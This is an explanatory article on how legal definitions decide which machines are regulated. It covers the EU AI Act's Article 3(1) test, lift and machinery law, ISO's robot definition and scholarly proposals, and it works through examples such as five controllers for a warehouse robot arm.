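# How legal definitions of AI system and robot decide which machines are regulated

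## What a legal definition does before any duty applies

Laws on artificial intelligence and robots apply only to things that fit their definitions. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (the AI Act) governs "AI systems", EU machinery law governs "machinery", and US states have passed statutes on subjects as narrow as sidewalk delivery robots. If a company's product fits the definition, the company may have to test it, document it and pay an outside body to inspect it before selling it. A company whose product falls just outside the definition may have none of these duties, even if its product is equally likely to hurt someone. Robots are harder to classify than most goods because one robot can combine a mechanical body, control software and a model that another firm trained, and each part may meet a different definition.

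To find out whether a law binds them, companies and their lawyers work through five steps: the definition (whether the law covers the product), the exclusions, the classification (how strict the rules for it are), the role (which company owes the duty) and the date. If a product falls outside the definition or within an exclusion, the analysis ends before classification. Many EU laws list exclusions before definitions, but the logic is the same. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also follow this logic. A system must meet the AI Act's definition of an AI system before it can be classified as "high-risk", the class that carries the Act's main duties.

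At several of these steps, the seller's description of the product counts as evidence. EU lawyers use the term "intended purpose" for the use that the company states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A company therefore has some limited control over which rules it faces. In its draft, the Commission warns that if a company presents an AI system as useful for nearly everything, regulators will treat high-risk uses as intended unless the company consistently rules them out. Forbidding a use in the terms of service does not help if the advertising promotes it.

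### A lift, from definition to date

An ordinary passenger lift makes a good first example because its law is old and fairly settled. The EU rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/33/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually known as the Lifts Directive. (An EU directive obliges member states to pass national laws to the same effect, while an EU regulation applies directly.)

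Under the definition, a lift serves specific levels and has a carrier, the part that holds people or goods, which moves along rigid guides at more than 15 degrees to the horizontal. An appliance that follows a fixed course without rigid guides also counts. The lift must permanently serve a building or other construction. It must also carry people, or carry goods in a carrier that a person can enter and control from inside. A dumb waiter, the small hoist that takes plates from a restaurant's kitchen to its dining room, is not covered because nobody can enter it.

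The Lifts Directive then lists eleven exclusions, including construction site hoists, mine winding gear, escalators, stage lifts for performers and any lifting appliance that moves at 0.15 metres per second or slower. A platform that raises a wheelchair user at 0.15 metres per second is therefore outside the directive, but would be covered at 0.16. The slower platform is still regulated. The European Commission explains on its page about lifts that machinery law or the EU's cableway rules cover the lifting devices that the directive excludes.

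Classification decides how a company must show, before sale, that its product meets the legal requirements, a process called conformity assessment. EU product law has eight main procedures, called modules A to H, and legislators choose among them for each kind of product. Under module A, which suits simple, low-risk products, the manufacturer does the whole assessment itself. By contrast, every procedure available for lifts includes a check by an independent body, known as third-party conformity assessment. For example, the installer can have a model lift examined and then arrange a final inspection of each copy, or have a single lift verified.

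The independent body must be a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved for the work and reported to the Commission and the other member states. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Notification* describes NANDO, the electronic system through which authorities send these reports and where anyone can find the full list of notified bodies. Under the Lifts Directive, a notified body may not design, install, own or maintain the lifts it assesses. It also may not tie the pay of its assessors or top managers to the number or results of its assessments.

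Companies rarely work out from first principles what "safe" requires. They follow a harmonised standard, which *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) defines as a standard that a recognised European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal, a lift that conforms to the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities take it to meet the requirements the standard covers. The installer then signs a declaration and fixes the CE marking to the lift car, followed by the notified body's number. The CE marking is a declaration by the company, not a government department, that its product meets the EU rules that require the mark.

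For most products, these duties fall on the manufacturer, the company that makes the product or has it made and markets it under its own name. The AI Act's equivalent is the provider, who does the same for an AI system. For lifts, the main duties instead fall on the installer, the person or firm that takes responsibility for the lift's design, manufacture, installation and placing on the market. This makes sense because a lift is not really a working product until it is installed. In the Lifts Directive, "manufacturer" means only the maker of safety components for lifts. An importer that sells one of these safety components under its own trade mark also takes on the manufacturer's duties. Under the AI Act, a business takes on the provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of an AI system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

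Finally, the rules that apply depend on the date a product was placed on the market, which means supplied commercially for use in the EU. The 2014 rules on lifts took full effect on 20 April 2016, and a lift that its installer placed on the market before then, under the previous directive of 1995, remains lawful.

If the lift has an AI system that times the closing of the doors and detects obstacles, the AI Act applies alongside the Lifts Directive, and the five steps start again. The European Commission's draft uses this example. The developer may have designed the system only for efficiency, but a malfunction could injure a passenger, so it may count as a safety component, the kind of part that can make AI high-risk. The lift must undergo third-party assessment anyway, which satisfies the other condition for that class. The draft predates the EU's July 2026 amendment of the AI Act, but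 the example still holds because an AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies under the new text. The provider is whoever markets the door system under its own name, which may or may not be the firm that installs the lift.

The date step has changed, and high-risk duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. According to the recitals, or explanatory notes, of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which made the July amendment, whether the duties apply depends on when the first unit of a given type and model is sold. A company that launches its door system in July 2028 can therefore keep selling identical units for years without the new duties, as long as it makes no significant change to the design, while a competitor that launches a comparable system that September must meet the duties from its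 first sale. Providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event.

### Gap and overreach

A definition can fail by leaving out a risky machine, which is a gap, or by including a harmless one, which is overreach. The Lifts Directive excludes the slow wheelchair platform, but this is not a gap because machinery law covers it. Identifying a gap therefore requires checking all the laws that might cover the machine, and their dates.

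The European Parliament and Council concluded that the AI Act's original definition of a safety component was too unclear for providers to apply and risked extending the high-risk class further than the actual risks justified. Their 2026 amendment therefore ties "safety function" to the intended purpose that the provider sets. This is easier to apply, but it gives the provider more say over whether a component qualifies. The separate test of what happens when the system fails limits that influence, and the Commission's draft acknowledges that a provider has much less control over a classification that depends on how the system behaves.

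The amendment took AI in machinery out of the direct reach of most of the AI Act's high-risk duties. The legislators worried that this could leave such machines without equivalent rules for a time, so they ordered the Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028. A delegated act is a measure that the Commission adopts, under a power given by Parliament and Council, to supplement a law or amend its non-essential parts. Either institution can block one. For delegated acts under the AI Act, they have three months to object and can extend that by three more. Many of the legal requirements for AI-driven machines will therefore depend on a text written after the definitions.

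### The four bodies of law

The AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights. It applies to "AI systems", roughly machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce their output, but excludes those that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties were delayed, partly because standards were missing, and apply from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one harmonised standard, on quality management, was out by October 2026.

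The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, protects the health and safety of people who use machines or come near them. Its first definition, "machinery", in most cases means an assembly with moving parts and a drive system, so most robots with arms or wheels meet it. The Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The general framework behind it may also change. In June 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described the Commission's plan for a "European product act", which groups reviews of the rules on standards, market surveillance and the common legal framework for products.

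The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, protects people who suffer injury, property damage or loss of data because of a defective product. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The Directive applies only to a "product", a term that now expressly includes software. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still govern older ones.

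US state statutes start from different terms and date from different years because each legislature picks its own subject. In 2017, Virginia's legislature allowed "electric personal delivery devices" on sidewalks, within weight and speed limits that protect pedestrians. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, addresses catastrophic risks and starts from the term "frontier model", which depends on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Other state rules cover automated decision-making technology (ADMT) and protect people when software helps decide things such as who gets a job or a loan.

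### Before sale and after harm

The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation are safety rules, which bind a company before it sells anything, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The Product Liability Directive is a liability rule, which matters once harm has happened and someone wants compensation. State statutes include both kinds.

Whether a definition belongs to a safety rule or a liability rule affects who interprets it and when. Under a safety rule, the company first decides whether its own product meets the definition. Market surveillance authorities, the national inspectors of goods on sale, may later disagree, and in the EU only the Court of Justice can settle the meaning definitively. Under a liability rule, a judge interprets the definition with hindsight, after an accident has injured someone.

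Safety law also applies after the sale. Under the Lifts Directive, a national authority that finds a lift dangerous can order its recall even if the lift complies with every requirement. CE marking does not protect a company from compensation claims either. Safety definitions also affect liability cases. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if the injured person shows that it breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If no safety law covers the machine, the injured person cannot use this presumption and has to prove the defect some other way.

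## Why "robot" is hard to define in law

Some US state statutes define particular kinds of robot, such as delivery robots. The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation do not define "robot", although engineers have had a definition for years and the European Parliament asked for a legal one in 2017. The engineers' definition shows the difficulty, because it leaves unclear whether some ordinary machines are robots even though specialists wrote it.

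### The engineers' definition

*Robotics — Vocabulary* (ISO 8373:2021), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes for people who write robotics standards, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that performs "locomotion, manipulation or positioning". "Actuated" means that a motor or another power source moves the mechanism. Autonomy is the ability to carry out intended tasks based on "current state and sensing", without human intervention.

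A dishwasher is not a robot, because it only sprays dishes where a person has stacked them and does not travel, handle or position anything. It does run a program and have powered parts, and many models measure how dirty the water is and adjust the wash, which looks like a degree of autonomy. If the manufacturer added a small arm that unloaded the racks, the dishwasher would probably qualify as a robot.

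A factory arm that repeats one recorded welding path is harder to classify. It runs a program, has powered joints and positions a torch, but its autonomy is doubtful. Its controller senses only the angles of the arm's own joints, so the arm will run the weld even if nobody has loaded a part. The ISO definition sets no minimum degree of autonomy, and a note to it lists only the quality of decision-making and independence from humans as ways to evaluate autonomy.

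ISO defines "industrial robot" separately, as a reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three programmable axes, for use in industrial automation. This definition does not mention autonomy, so the welding arm qualifies if the factory can reprogram it for other work, but an arm built for a single motion does not. The draft of the next edition, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), adds a note that sorts robots into industrial, service and medical ones. The note implies that every industrial robot is a robot, but the draft does not change the main definition, which sets no minimum degree of autonomy.

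A bomb-disposal machine that an officer steers by joystick lacks autonomy, because a person makes every decision. ISO uses the term "robotic device" for a mechanism that uses robotic technology but lacks some characteristic of a robot, and gives a "teleoperated remote manipulator" as an example. If the manufacturer adds software that drives the machine back to its starting point when the radio link fails, the machine gains some autonomy and is arguably a robot, although its hardware has not changed.

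A chatbot has no mechanism, so it is not a robot in ISO's vocabulary. It may make far more complicated decisions than the welding arm, but ISO counts software only as part of a robot's control system.

ISO wrote these terms for its own documents, where an unclear borderline case does little harm. In a statute, the phrase "a degree of autonomy" could decide which companies must pay for testing. Without better guidance on autonomy, legislators use a robot's shape instead, according to *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. The foundation gives two federal bills as examples. The Humanoid ROBOT Act of 2025 addresses national security risks from humanoids made in certain countries, and it covers robots with a head, torso, arms and legs or any other shape that resembles a human silhouette. Two-armed robots on wheels have since become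 popular, and a court would have to decide whether the bill covers them. The GUARD Act of 2026 covers robots that move on two or four limbs, which excludes wheeled and six-legged robots. This leaves a gap, because an attacker could take over a wheeled robot or steal its data as easily as a walking one. *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026), also from the foundation, proposes classifying a robot's body and its level of autonomy separately.

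### The European Parliament's "smart robot"

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) asked the Commission to propose legislation, including common EU definitions of "smart autonomous robots" and their subcategories. As a resolution, it does not bind companies.

Parliament wanted definitions because it was considering a register of advanced robots, compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, which would apply only to some robots. It also asked the Commission to consider whether, in the long run, the most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. All of these ideas need a clear line between robots and other machines.

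Parliament listed five characteristics of a smart robot for the Commission to take into consideration:

- It gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, and it analyses the data.
- It learns from experience and interaction (an optional criterion).
- It has at least a minor physical support.
- It adapts its behaviour to its environment.
- It is not alive in the biological sense.

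The annex to the same resolution gives a different list. It does not mark learning as optional, it leaves out the criterion that a robot is not alive, and its entry on physical support refers only to the form of that support.

Parliament's main list reverses ISO's result for two of the four machines above. A dishwasher with a dirt sensor collects and analyses data, adapts its wash, has a body and is not alive, so it could count as a smart robot. Under the annex, it qualifies only if it also learns. The welding arm does not qualify under either list because it does not adapt, although arms like it are among the most familiar industrial robots. The chatbot's status depends on whether the server it runs on counts as a "minor physical support". A register or an insurance duty based on this wording would have led to disputes over whether household appliances are robots, though Parliament did not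 present the list as a finished test and the Commission could have tightened it.

The Commission never turned the list into a general law on robots. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, describes a piecemeal response of expert groups on ethics and liability, then the AI Act and an update of the existing machinery rules. Mahler notes that the word "robot" has no function in the Machinery Regulation, which covers powered assemblies with at least one moving part. Comparing this with ISO's definition, Mahler concludes that robots will regularly count as machinery but that much machinery is not robotic, because machinery does not need a program and a person may steer it. EU law can therefore cover nearly all physical robots, except those the Regulation excludes, without defining them.

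The machinery definition suits a safety law because it includes both joystick-driven and autonomous machines, and either can crush someone's hand. Whether the law applies therefore does not depend on autonomy, the most uncertain part of ISO's definition. Autonomy matters later, when the Regulation adds requirements for certain machines, such as a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machinery.

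Some difficulties remain even when a law leaves out the word "robot". Mahler notes that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation both refer to "varying levels of autonomy" without defining them, so it is unclear whether they cover machines with very little autonomy. The two laws also use slightly different terms for similar ideas, which may add to companies' costs. Mahler also finds that the Machinery Regulation focuses on safety and so covers only part of what Parliament had in mind for robots in society.

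### Regulating conduct instead of things

In *You Might Be a Robot* (2020), the legal scholars Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley argue that there may be no right definition of robots or AI, because the technologies are varied and change quickly. They doubt that a better definition would help, since even a careful one may soon be too broad, too narrow or irrelevant.

Insurance Journal's *How Laws Will Tell Humans From Robots Is No Joke* (2019) recounts a finding that many refrigerators are technically "federal interest computers" under a US cybersecurity statute of the 1980s. The statute overreaches because its drafters did not foresee how many ordinary objects would one day contain computers.

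As another example, US federal safety standards for motor vehicles presumed that only humans drive when Casey and Lemley were writing. A rule meant to make roads safer could therefore shut out automated drivers even if they were safer than people.

Casey and Lemley's main recommendation is to "regulate verbs, not nouns", meaning to make rules about behaviour. Insurance Journal compares this with the US Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, which targets software used by ticket touts. The act restricts attempts to get around the checks that ticketing websites use to block bots, without relying on a definition of "scalper bot". Where a law has to distinguish robots from other things, Casey and Lemley would have courts decide case by case, using six functional criteria. They call this approach Turing's Razor, after the computer scientist Alan Turing, who proposed judging a machine's intelligence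 by its behaviour. If a definition is unavoidable, they want regulators, not legislators, to write it and to treat it as temporary.

Nevada's early law on driverless cars partly supports Casey and Lemley's argument. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Bots of the Internet, Reveal Yourselves!*, recalls that luxury carmakers protested because the law's definition of autonomous vehicles covered technology in their cars. The definition was too broad, as Casey and Lemley would expect, but the legislature then rewrote it, so a bad definition need not be permanent.

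The main objection to deciding case by case what counts as a robot is that companies and inspectors need to know in advance which products a law covers. A rule about conduct works well when there is conduct to judge, as with a car that runs a red light, but a duty to test a product before sale applies when nothing has gone wrong yet. Inspectors need to know which products to check, and manufacturers need to know whether to book a notified body before they start production. If the decision is left to a court, a manufacturer may not learn that its machine is a robot until after an accident. The case-by-case approach fits liability law better, but even the Product Liability Directive has to define "product".

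### Defining techniques, uses and abilities

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, grounds this need for certainty in constitutional principles. The EU's Court of Justice requires rules that let people know exactly what their obligations are. In the United States, a statute violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning. From these and other principles, Schuett derives six requirements for a legal definition:

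- It does not include cases that need no regulation.
- It does not leave out cases that do.
- It is precise.
- People without expert knowledge can understand it.
- Applying it takes little effort and only the information that is typically available.
- It can accommodate technical progress.

Schuett applies the six requirements to existing definitions of AI, not of robots. In Schuett's view, these definitions fail the first three, may or may not meet the next two, and meet the last. Schuett therefore shares Casey and Lemley's doubts about broad labels, and quotes their call for "rules that regulate unsafe driving behavior" in place of rules on whether a car is a robot. Schuett differs from them on what should follow, arguing that if legislators leave a vague term to the courts, judges face the same problem and have to meet the same requirements. Schuett concedes that legal tradition matters,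 since lawyers from civil law countries tend to prefer definitions in statutes, while common law lawyers are more used to definitions that courts develop.

Schuett instead proposes defining the causes of the risk, which fall into three groups: the technique (how a system is made), the application (what it is used for) and the capability (what it can do). Reinforcement learning, in which software learns from reward signals, is a technique, and facial recognition is an application. One capability is physical interaction, which Schuett defines as the ability to perceive the physical environment with sensors and manipulate it with effectors. Courts and companies can apply these terms more easily than "AI" or "robot".

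None of the three is enough alone. An industrial robot and a vending machine can both manipulate their surroundings, but they pose very different risks. Schuett therefore recommends combining them. For example, a regulation could cover facial recognition systems that are used in law enforcement and based on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). Combining conditions reduces overreach but makes gaps more likely. A police force could avoid this regulation by buying a system trained another way. Schuett also considers it unknown whether definitions based on today's techniques will stay useful.

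Evidence suggests that the broad terms mean different things to different readers. In the first of two 2019 surveys reported in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019), 98 AI researchers rated on a seven-point scale whether six technologies were based on AI. The share who at least somewhat agreed was 93% for the voice assistant Siri, 80% for automated licence plate readers, 74% for software that compares police booking photos, 11% for infrared cameras and zero for binoculars. The researchers were most divided on the Roomba vacuum cleaner, the only robot on the list. A Roomba senses its surroundings and moves by itself, so it fits ISO's definition of a robot comfortably, but only 60% agreed that it was AI.

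Krafft and colleagues then compared how researchers and policy documents define AI. They sorted definitions by whether they measured machines against humans or against an ideal of correct reasoning or successful action. Of the 18 researchers who wrote their own definition, 72% used the ideal type. The group was small, and the two people who coded the answers initially agreed on only 56% of them, but in the second survey, 65% of the researchers also preferred a definition of the ideal type when choosing among four samples.

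The team analysed 40 English-language policy documents that governments, non-governmental organisations and companies published between 2017 and 2019. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions in the rest, 57% compared AI with human thought or behaviour. The word "human" appeared in 62% of the policy definitions and 28% of the researchers' definitions. The documents were mostly guidelines, not statutes, so they show how people in policy talked about AI rather than how legislators draft laws.

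Officials may overlook systems already in use because those systems do not seem human enough. Earlier work by members of the same team found that government employees did not regard licence plate readers or booking photo software as AI, although most of the surveyed researchers did. If a law had covered "AI" without explaining the term, those employees might have left both products out.

Krafft and colleagues recommend a definition like the one adopted in 2019 by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, and it does not compare machines with people. Schuett considers such wording far too broad, since it also includes game-playing software. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act combined similar wording with a list of techniques and a list of high-risk applications. In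 a revised version of the paper, Schuett called combining the two lists reasonable but thought the general wording about outputs played no meaningful role. The final Act dropped the list of techniques and kept a general definition close to the OECD's, so the limits on which systems are regulated come mostly from the rules on high-risk systems.

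## The EU test for an AI system

The AI Act's definition of an AI system, in Article 3(1), has applied since 2 February 2025. The Act does not cover software that falls outside this definition, except through its separate rules for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements, so the definition matters most for software in sensitive uses, such as scoring borrowers. According to the law blog Data Protection Report, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for breaches of the high-risk duties and 7% for banned practices.

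The European Commission (2025) published guidelines on the definition on 6 February 2025 as C(2025) 924. In April, the Commission had approved them but not yet formally adopted them, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025). The later version, the Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), is dated 29 July and numbered C(2025) 5053. It does not bind companies, inspectors or courts.

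### The seven elements

The Commission splits Article 3(1) into seven elements:

1. The product must be "a machine-based system". This means that it runs on hardware and software. The Commission includes quantum computers and even biological systems that compute, so the element excludes nothing that a computer controls.
2. It must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The Commission excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand.
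3. It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which means that it can go on learning in use. The word "may" makes this optional, so a system that never changes after sale can still qualify.
4. It works "for explicit or implicit objectives". A developer can code a goal directly, such as a cost to minimise, or the goal can arise from the training data. Every program serves some goal, so this excludes nothing.
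5. It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". This element separates AI from ordinary software.
6. The outputs are things "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The Commission accepts that ordinary software also makes predictions and recommendations.
7. The outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments". Moving a robot arm is enough, and so is changing data. In Linklaters' *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, the law firm's commentary on the guidelines, it is unclear what this adds to simply producing an output.

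The autonomy element excludes a few machines, including the joystick-driven bomb-disposal machine. If software lets that machine drive back by itself, it meets the autonomy element but must still meet the inference element. A program that produces its output by itself is still autonomous even if a person types in the data. Linklaters objects that most programs run without further intervention once written, and gives Microsoft Word as an example.

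The Commission describes an autonomous output as one that no human has manually controlled or "explicitly and exactly specified". This could be read strictly to exclude every program whose rules people wrote, which would make autonomy nearly the same requirement as inference. Otherwise, most conventional software meets the autonomy requirement. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026), a study from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, concludes that autonomy is secondary and that inference is the distinguishing feature.

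### From a list of techniques to the word "infers"

The annex to the Commission's 2021 proposal listed machine learning, but Poretschkin recalls that it also listed general statistical procedures and optimisation methods. Critics objected that it would cover many conventional programs. On a literal reading, even a spreadsheet that fits a trend line to past sales and forecasts next month's could have counted as AI. Other critics feared that the list might miss later inventions if the EU didn't update it fast enough.

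The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate laws, removed the annex in a compromise draft and moved the techniques into two recitals, one on machine learning and one on logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The draft expressly listed logistic regression as machine learning. This standard statistical method estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default, and its status is still disputed.

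In November 2023, while the EU institutions were finishing the Act, the OECD revised its 2019 definition of an AI system. The new version requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs, adds "content" to the examples of outputs and allows for implicit objectives. The EU adopted nearly the same wording, and several US states later borrowed from it too. The OECD mentions autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence about how AI systems differ from each other. The EU moved both into the definition itself, which helps to explain why Article 3(1) mentions adaptiveness even though a system need not have it. The text was still the same after the July 2026 amendment took effect, according to *Article 3*, an online copy kept by the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

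### What counts as inference

Statisticians use "inference" for drawing conclusions about a population from a sample, and machine-learning engineers use it for running a trained model on new data. The Act's meaning is broader than the engineers'. In Recital 12, inference covers both the process of obtaining outputs and a capability to derive "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". The European Commission links the process mainly to the system's use and the capability mainly to its development. It reads the phrase about inferring "how to generate outputs" as referring to development.

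This interpretation keeps neural networks inside the definition. A neural network is software whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers learned in training. Developers often freeze those numbers before release, and the network then applies the same arithmetic to every input, much as an ordinary program does. It still counts as AI because the numbers came from training data rather than from a programmer.

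Recital 12 names two families of techniques that enable inference. One is machine learning, which the Commission illustrates with a spam filter that learns from emails people have labelled. The other is logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that experts have encoded. The Commission's example is an early kind of medical program that diagnoses patients from their symptoms.

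The same recital excludes systems that are based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". But human experts also defined the rules in the medical program. Data Protection Report argues that the recital contradicts itself and that the Commission repeated and magnified the contradiction.

For systems that learn from data, Poretschkin offers a scale of five levels, according to how far data shape the path from input to output:

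- At level 0, people specify everything in advance.
- At level 1, people choose a formula and data set the numbers in it, as in logistic regression.
- At level 2, data choose among options that people have listed, such as which variables to use.
- At level 3, data build the structure itself, as when an algorithm grows a decision tree.
- At level 4, data also determine the features that the system works with, as in a neural network.

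Poretschkin considers level 0 certainly outside the definition and levels 3 and 4 inside it. The status of levels 1 and 2 is unclear. The scale does not cover logic-based systems, so it cannot resolve the problem of the medical program.

### The four excluded groups

The European Commission describes four groups of systems that may fall outside the definition. It accepts that some of them can infer "in a narrow manner", but considers their capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their own output too limited.

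- *Mathematical optimisation.* These systems improve, speed up or approximate established calculation methods. The examples include machine learning that approximates cloud physics inside a weather model, and software that predicts network traffic in order to share out a satellite's bandwidth.
- *Basic data processing.* This software follows fixed instructions. A database query for last month's customers belongs here, and so does a dashboard that charts sales without recommending anything.
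- *Classical heuristics.* These are rule-of-thumb methods that find good approximate answers without learning from data. The Commission's example is a chess program that uses minimax, a method that works through possible moves and replies and scores the resulting positions.
- *Simple prediction.* A basic statistical rule can match the performance of these systems. One example is a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's.

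The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and states that no exhaustive list of the systems that fall inside or outside it is possible. A manufacturer therefore has to compare its product with the Commission's examples, few of which concern robots.

### Five controllers for one robot arm

Suppose a manufacturer sells a warehouse robot arm that stacks boxes, with a choice of five controllers. Every version runs on a computer, serves a goal and moves physical objects, so only autonomy and inference can determine which versions are AI systems under the EU test.

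The simplest version replays a fixed motion program. An engineer guides the arm through a series of positions, and the controller repeats them exactly. People defined all the rules, so this version does not meet the inference element and is a clear case of basic data processing. It may also not meet the autonomy element, since a person specified every movement.

Many machines use a PID controller (the letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative). For each joint, it measures the error *e*, the difference between the position the joint should have and the position it actually has. It then calculates a motor command *u*:

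*u* = *K*p · *e* + *K*i · ∫*e* d*t* + *K*d · d*e*/d*t*

The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated past error and the speed at which the error is changing. The gains *K*p, *K*i and *K*d set the strength of each response. The controller corrects the arm without human help, so it has some autonomy. But if an engineer chose the gains, people defined both the formula and the gains, so the controller is not an AI system under recital 12. The Commission does not mention PID control, but its description of basic data processing fits it.

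The answer is less certain if the arm tunes itself. Auto-tuning software nudges each joint, records the response and calculates suitable gains. Data then determine three numbers in a formula that people chose, which is Poretschkin's level 1. The arm is arguably an AI system because it derived part of its control rule from data. But the Commission excludes some machine learning that estimates parameters for established physics models, and it treats long use of a method as a sign of basic processing. Engineers have tuned controllers automatically for decades, so the self-tuning arm is probably outside the definition, though this conclusion rests only on analogy.

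It is even harder to classify a controller that keeps changing its gains while the robot arm is working. The Commission distinguishes adjustments that improve a system's computational performance from adjustments to its decision-making model. New gains change how the arm moves, not how fast the controller calculates, so they do not fit the first category. They may not fit the second either, because it is doubtful whether a formula with three gains is a "decision-making model".

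A third version of the arm uses an expert system to decide where each box should go. Its software contains rules from experienced packers, such as putting heavy boxes below light ones, and an inference engine, a program that combines the rules. The Commission lists expert systems and inference engines as AI techniques and accepts that expert systems can be autonomous, so this arm is an AI system under its guidelines. The manufacturer could still argue from Recital 12 that the arm is not one, because people wrote every rule.

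Before the guidelines appeared, Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024) read the definition more narrowly in *AI Act for the Working Programmer*. In their view, a program that decides asylum cases by applying human-written rules directly to each case is not AI, however complex the rules are. A logic-based program would be AI only if it first worked out its own method of deciding cases. The team of computer scientists and lawyers doubts that such a program can exist, and the logicians they asked informally did not support the idea either. They allow for a possible exception in expert systems that reason in an elaborate way from a large knowledge base.

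According to Hermanns and colleagues, the legal scholar Krönke argues instead that complex rule-based systems should be covered because they can be as opaque as other AI. The Commission does not resolve the dispute. It counts early medical expert systems as AI but elsewhere refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. If the arm's manufacturer rewrote the packers' rules as ordinary if-then instructions, the software would look like basic data processing, although the arm would stack the boxes exactly as before.

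The fourth version has a path planner, which holds a geometric model of the arm and the obstacles around it and searches for the shortest route that avoids a collision. Nobody wrote the route in advance, but the planner has not learned anything from data. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques, which suggests that the planner is AI. But the Commission excludes its example of a chess program, which also searches. A planner that estimates the remaining distance to the goal to decide which routes to try first works similarly to a chess program that scores positions.

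The guidelines therefore support either answer for the planner. The chess example is probably the better guide, because it describes a specific program and "search" is only a general label. If so, a plain search planner is not an AI system. Adding a neural network might not change this. The optimisation tools the Commission excludes include models that supply "learned approximations, heuristics, or search strategies", so a network that only helps the planner find the same route sooner could also be excluded. A network that assesses which routes are safe would be much harder to exclude, since its training determines what the arm does.

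The fifth version uses a trained neural network that turns camera images into movements. The Commission gives a very similar example, a robot arm that learns to grasp objects by trial and error. The network is an AI system even if it stops learning before sale, because the definition does not require adaptiveness. Not every neural network is an AI system, though. If an engineer trained a small network only to replace a slow physics calculation inside a conventional controller, the manufacturer could argue that the optimisation exclusion applies.

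A warehouse arm might combine a neural network that locates the boxes, a planner that finds a route and PID controllers that drive the joints. Poretschkin argues that the whole workflow must be assessed and that the component with the highest level determines the result. Data Protection Report likewise doubts that an exclusion for simple methods would cover a system that combines them with other techniques. The arm as a whole would then be an AI system, but a PID motor drive sold separately would not.

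### Whether the exclusions fit the Act

Paragraph 42 of the guidelines, on optimisation, is the most disputed. In it, the Commission writes that certain models "have the capacity to infer" but "do not transcend 'basic data processing'". Under recital 12, however, an AI system's capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing because it enables "learning, reasoning or modelling". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that any one of these three is enough, so a system that infers must do more than basic data processing.

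It is also unclear what the paragraph excludes. It refers to systems that improve or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Data Protection Report reads this as possibly excluding regression itself, which would be welcome to banks and insurers that use it to assess credit and underwrite policies. ICCL reads it as excluding regression only in the context of improving optimisation, so on that reading a regression model that helps to decide who receives public benefits is still AI. Poretschkin objects that the paragraph describes something regression models do not normally do. Training them, like training any machine-learning model, is an optimisation problem because it means minimising errors, but the models do not normally speed up or approximate an optimisation method.

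To see how much depends on the answer, Poretschkin built two credit scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. A scorecard sorts people into bands, for example by monthly income, and gives points for each band. An algorithm set the bands and selected the variables for one scorecard, while people did both by hand for the other. Both used logistic regression to calculate the points. The automated scorecard scored 0.8517 and the manual one 0.8502 on a common measure of how well a model separates good borrowers from bad, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

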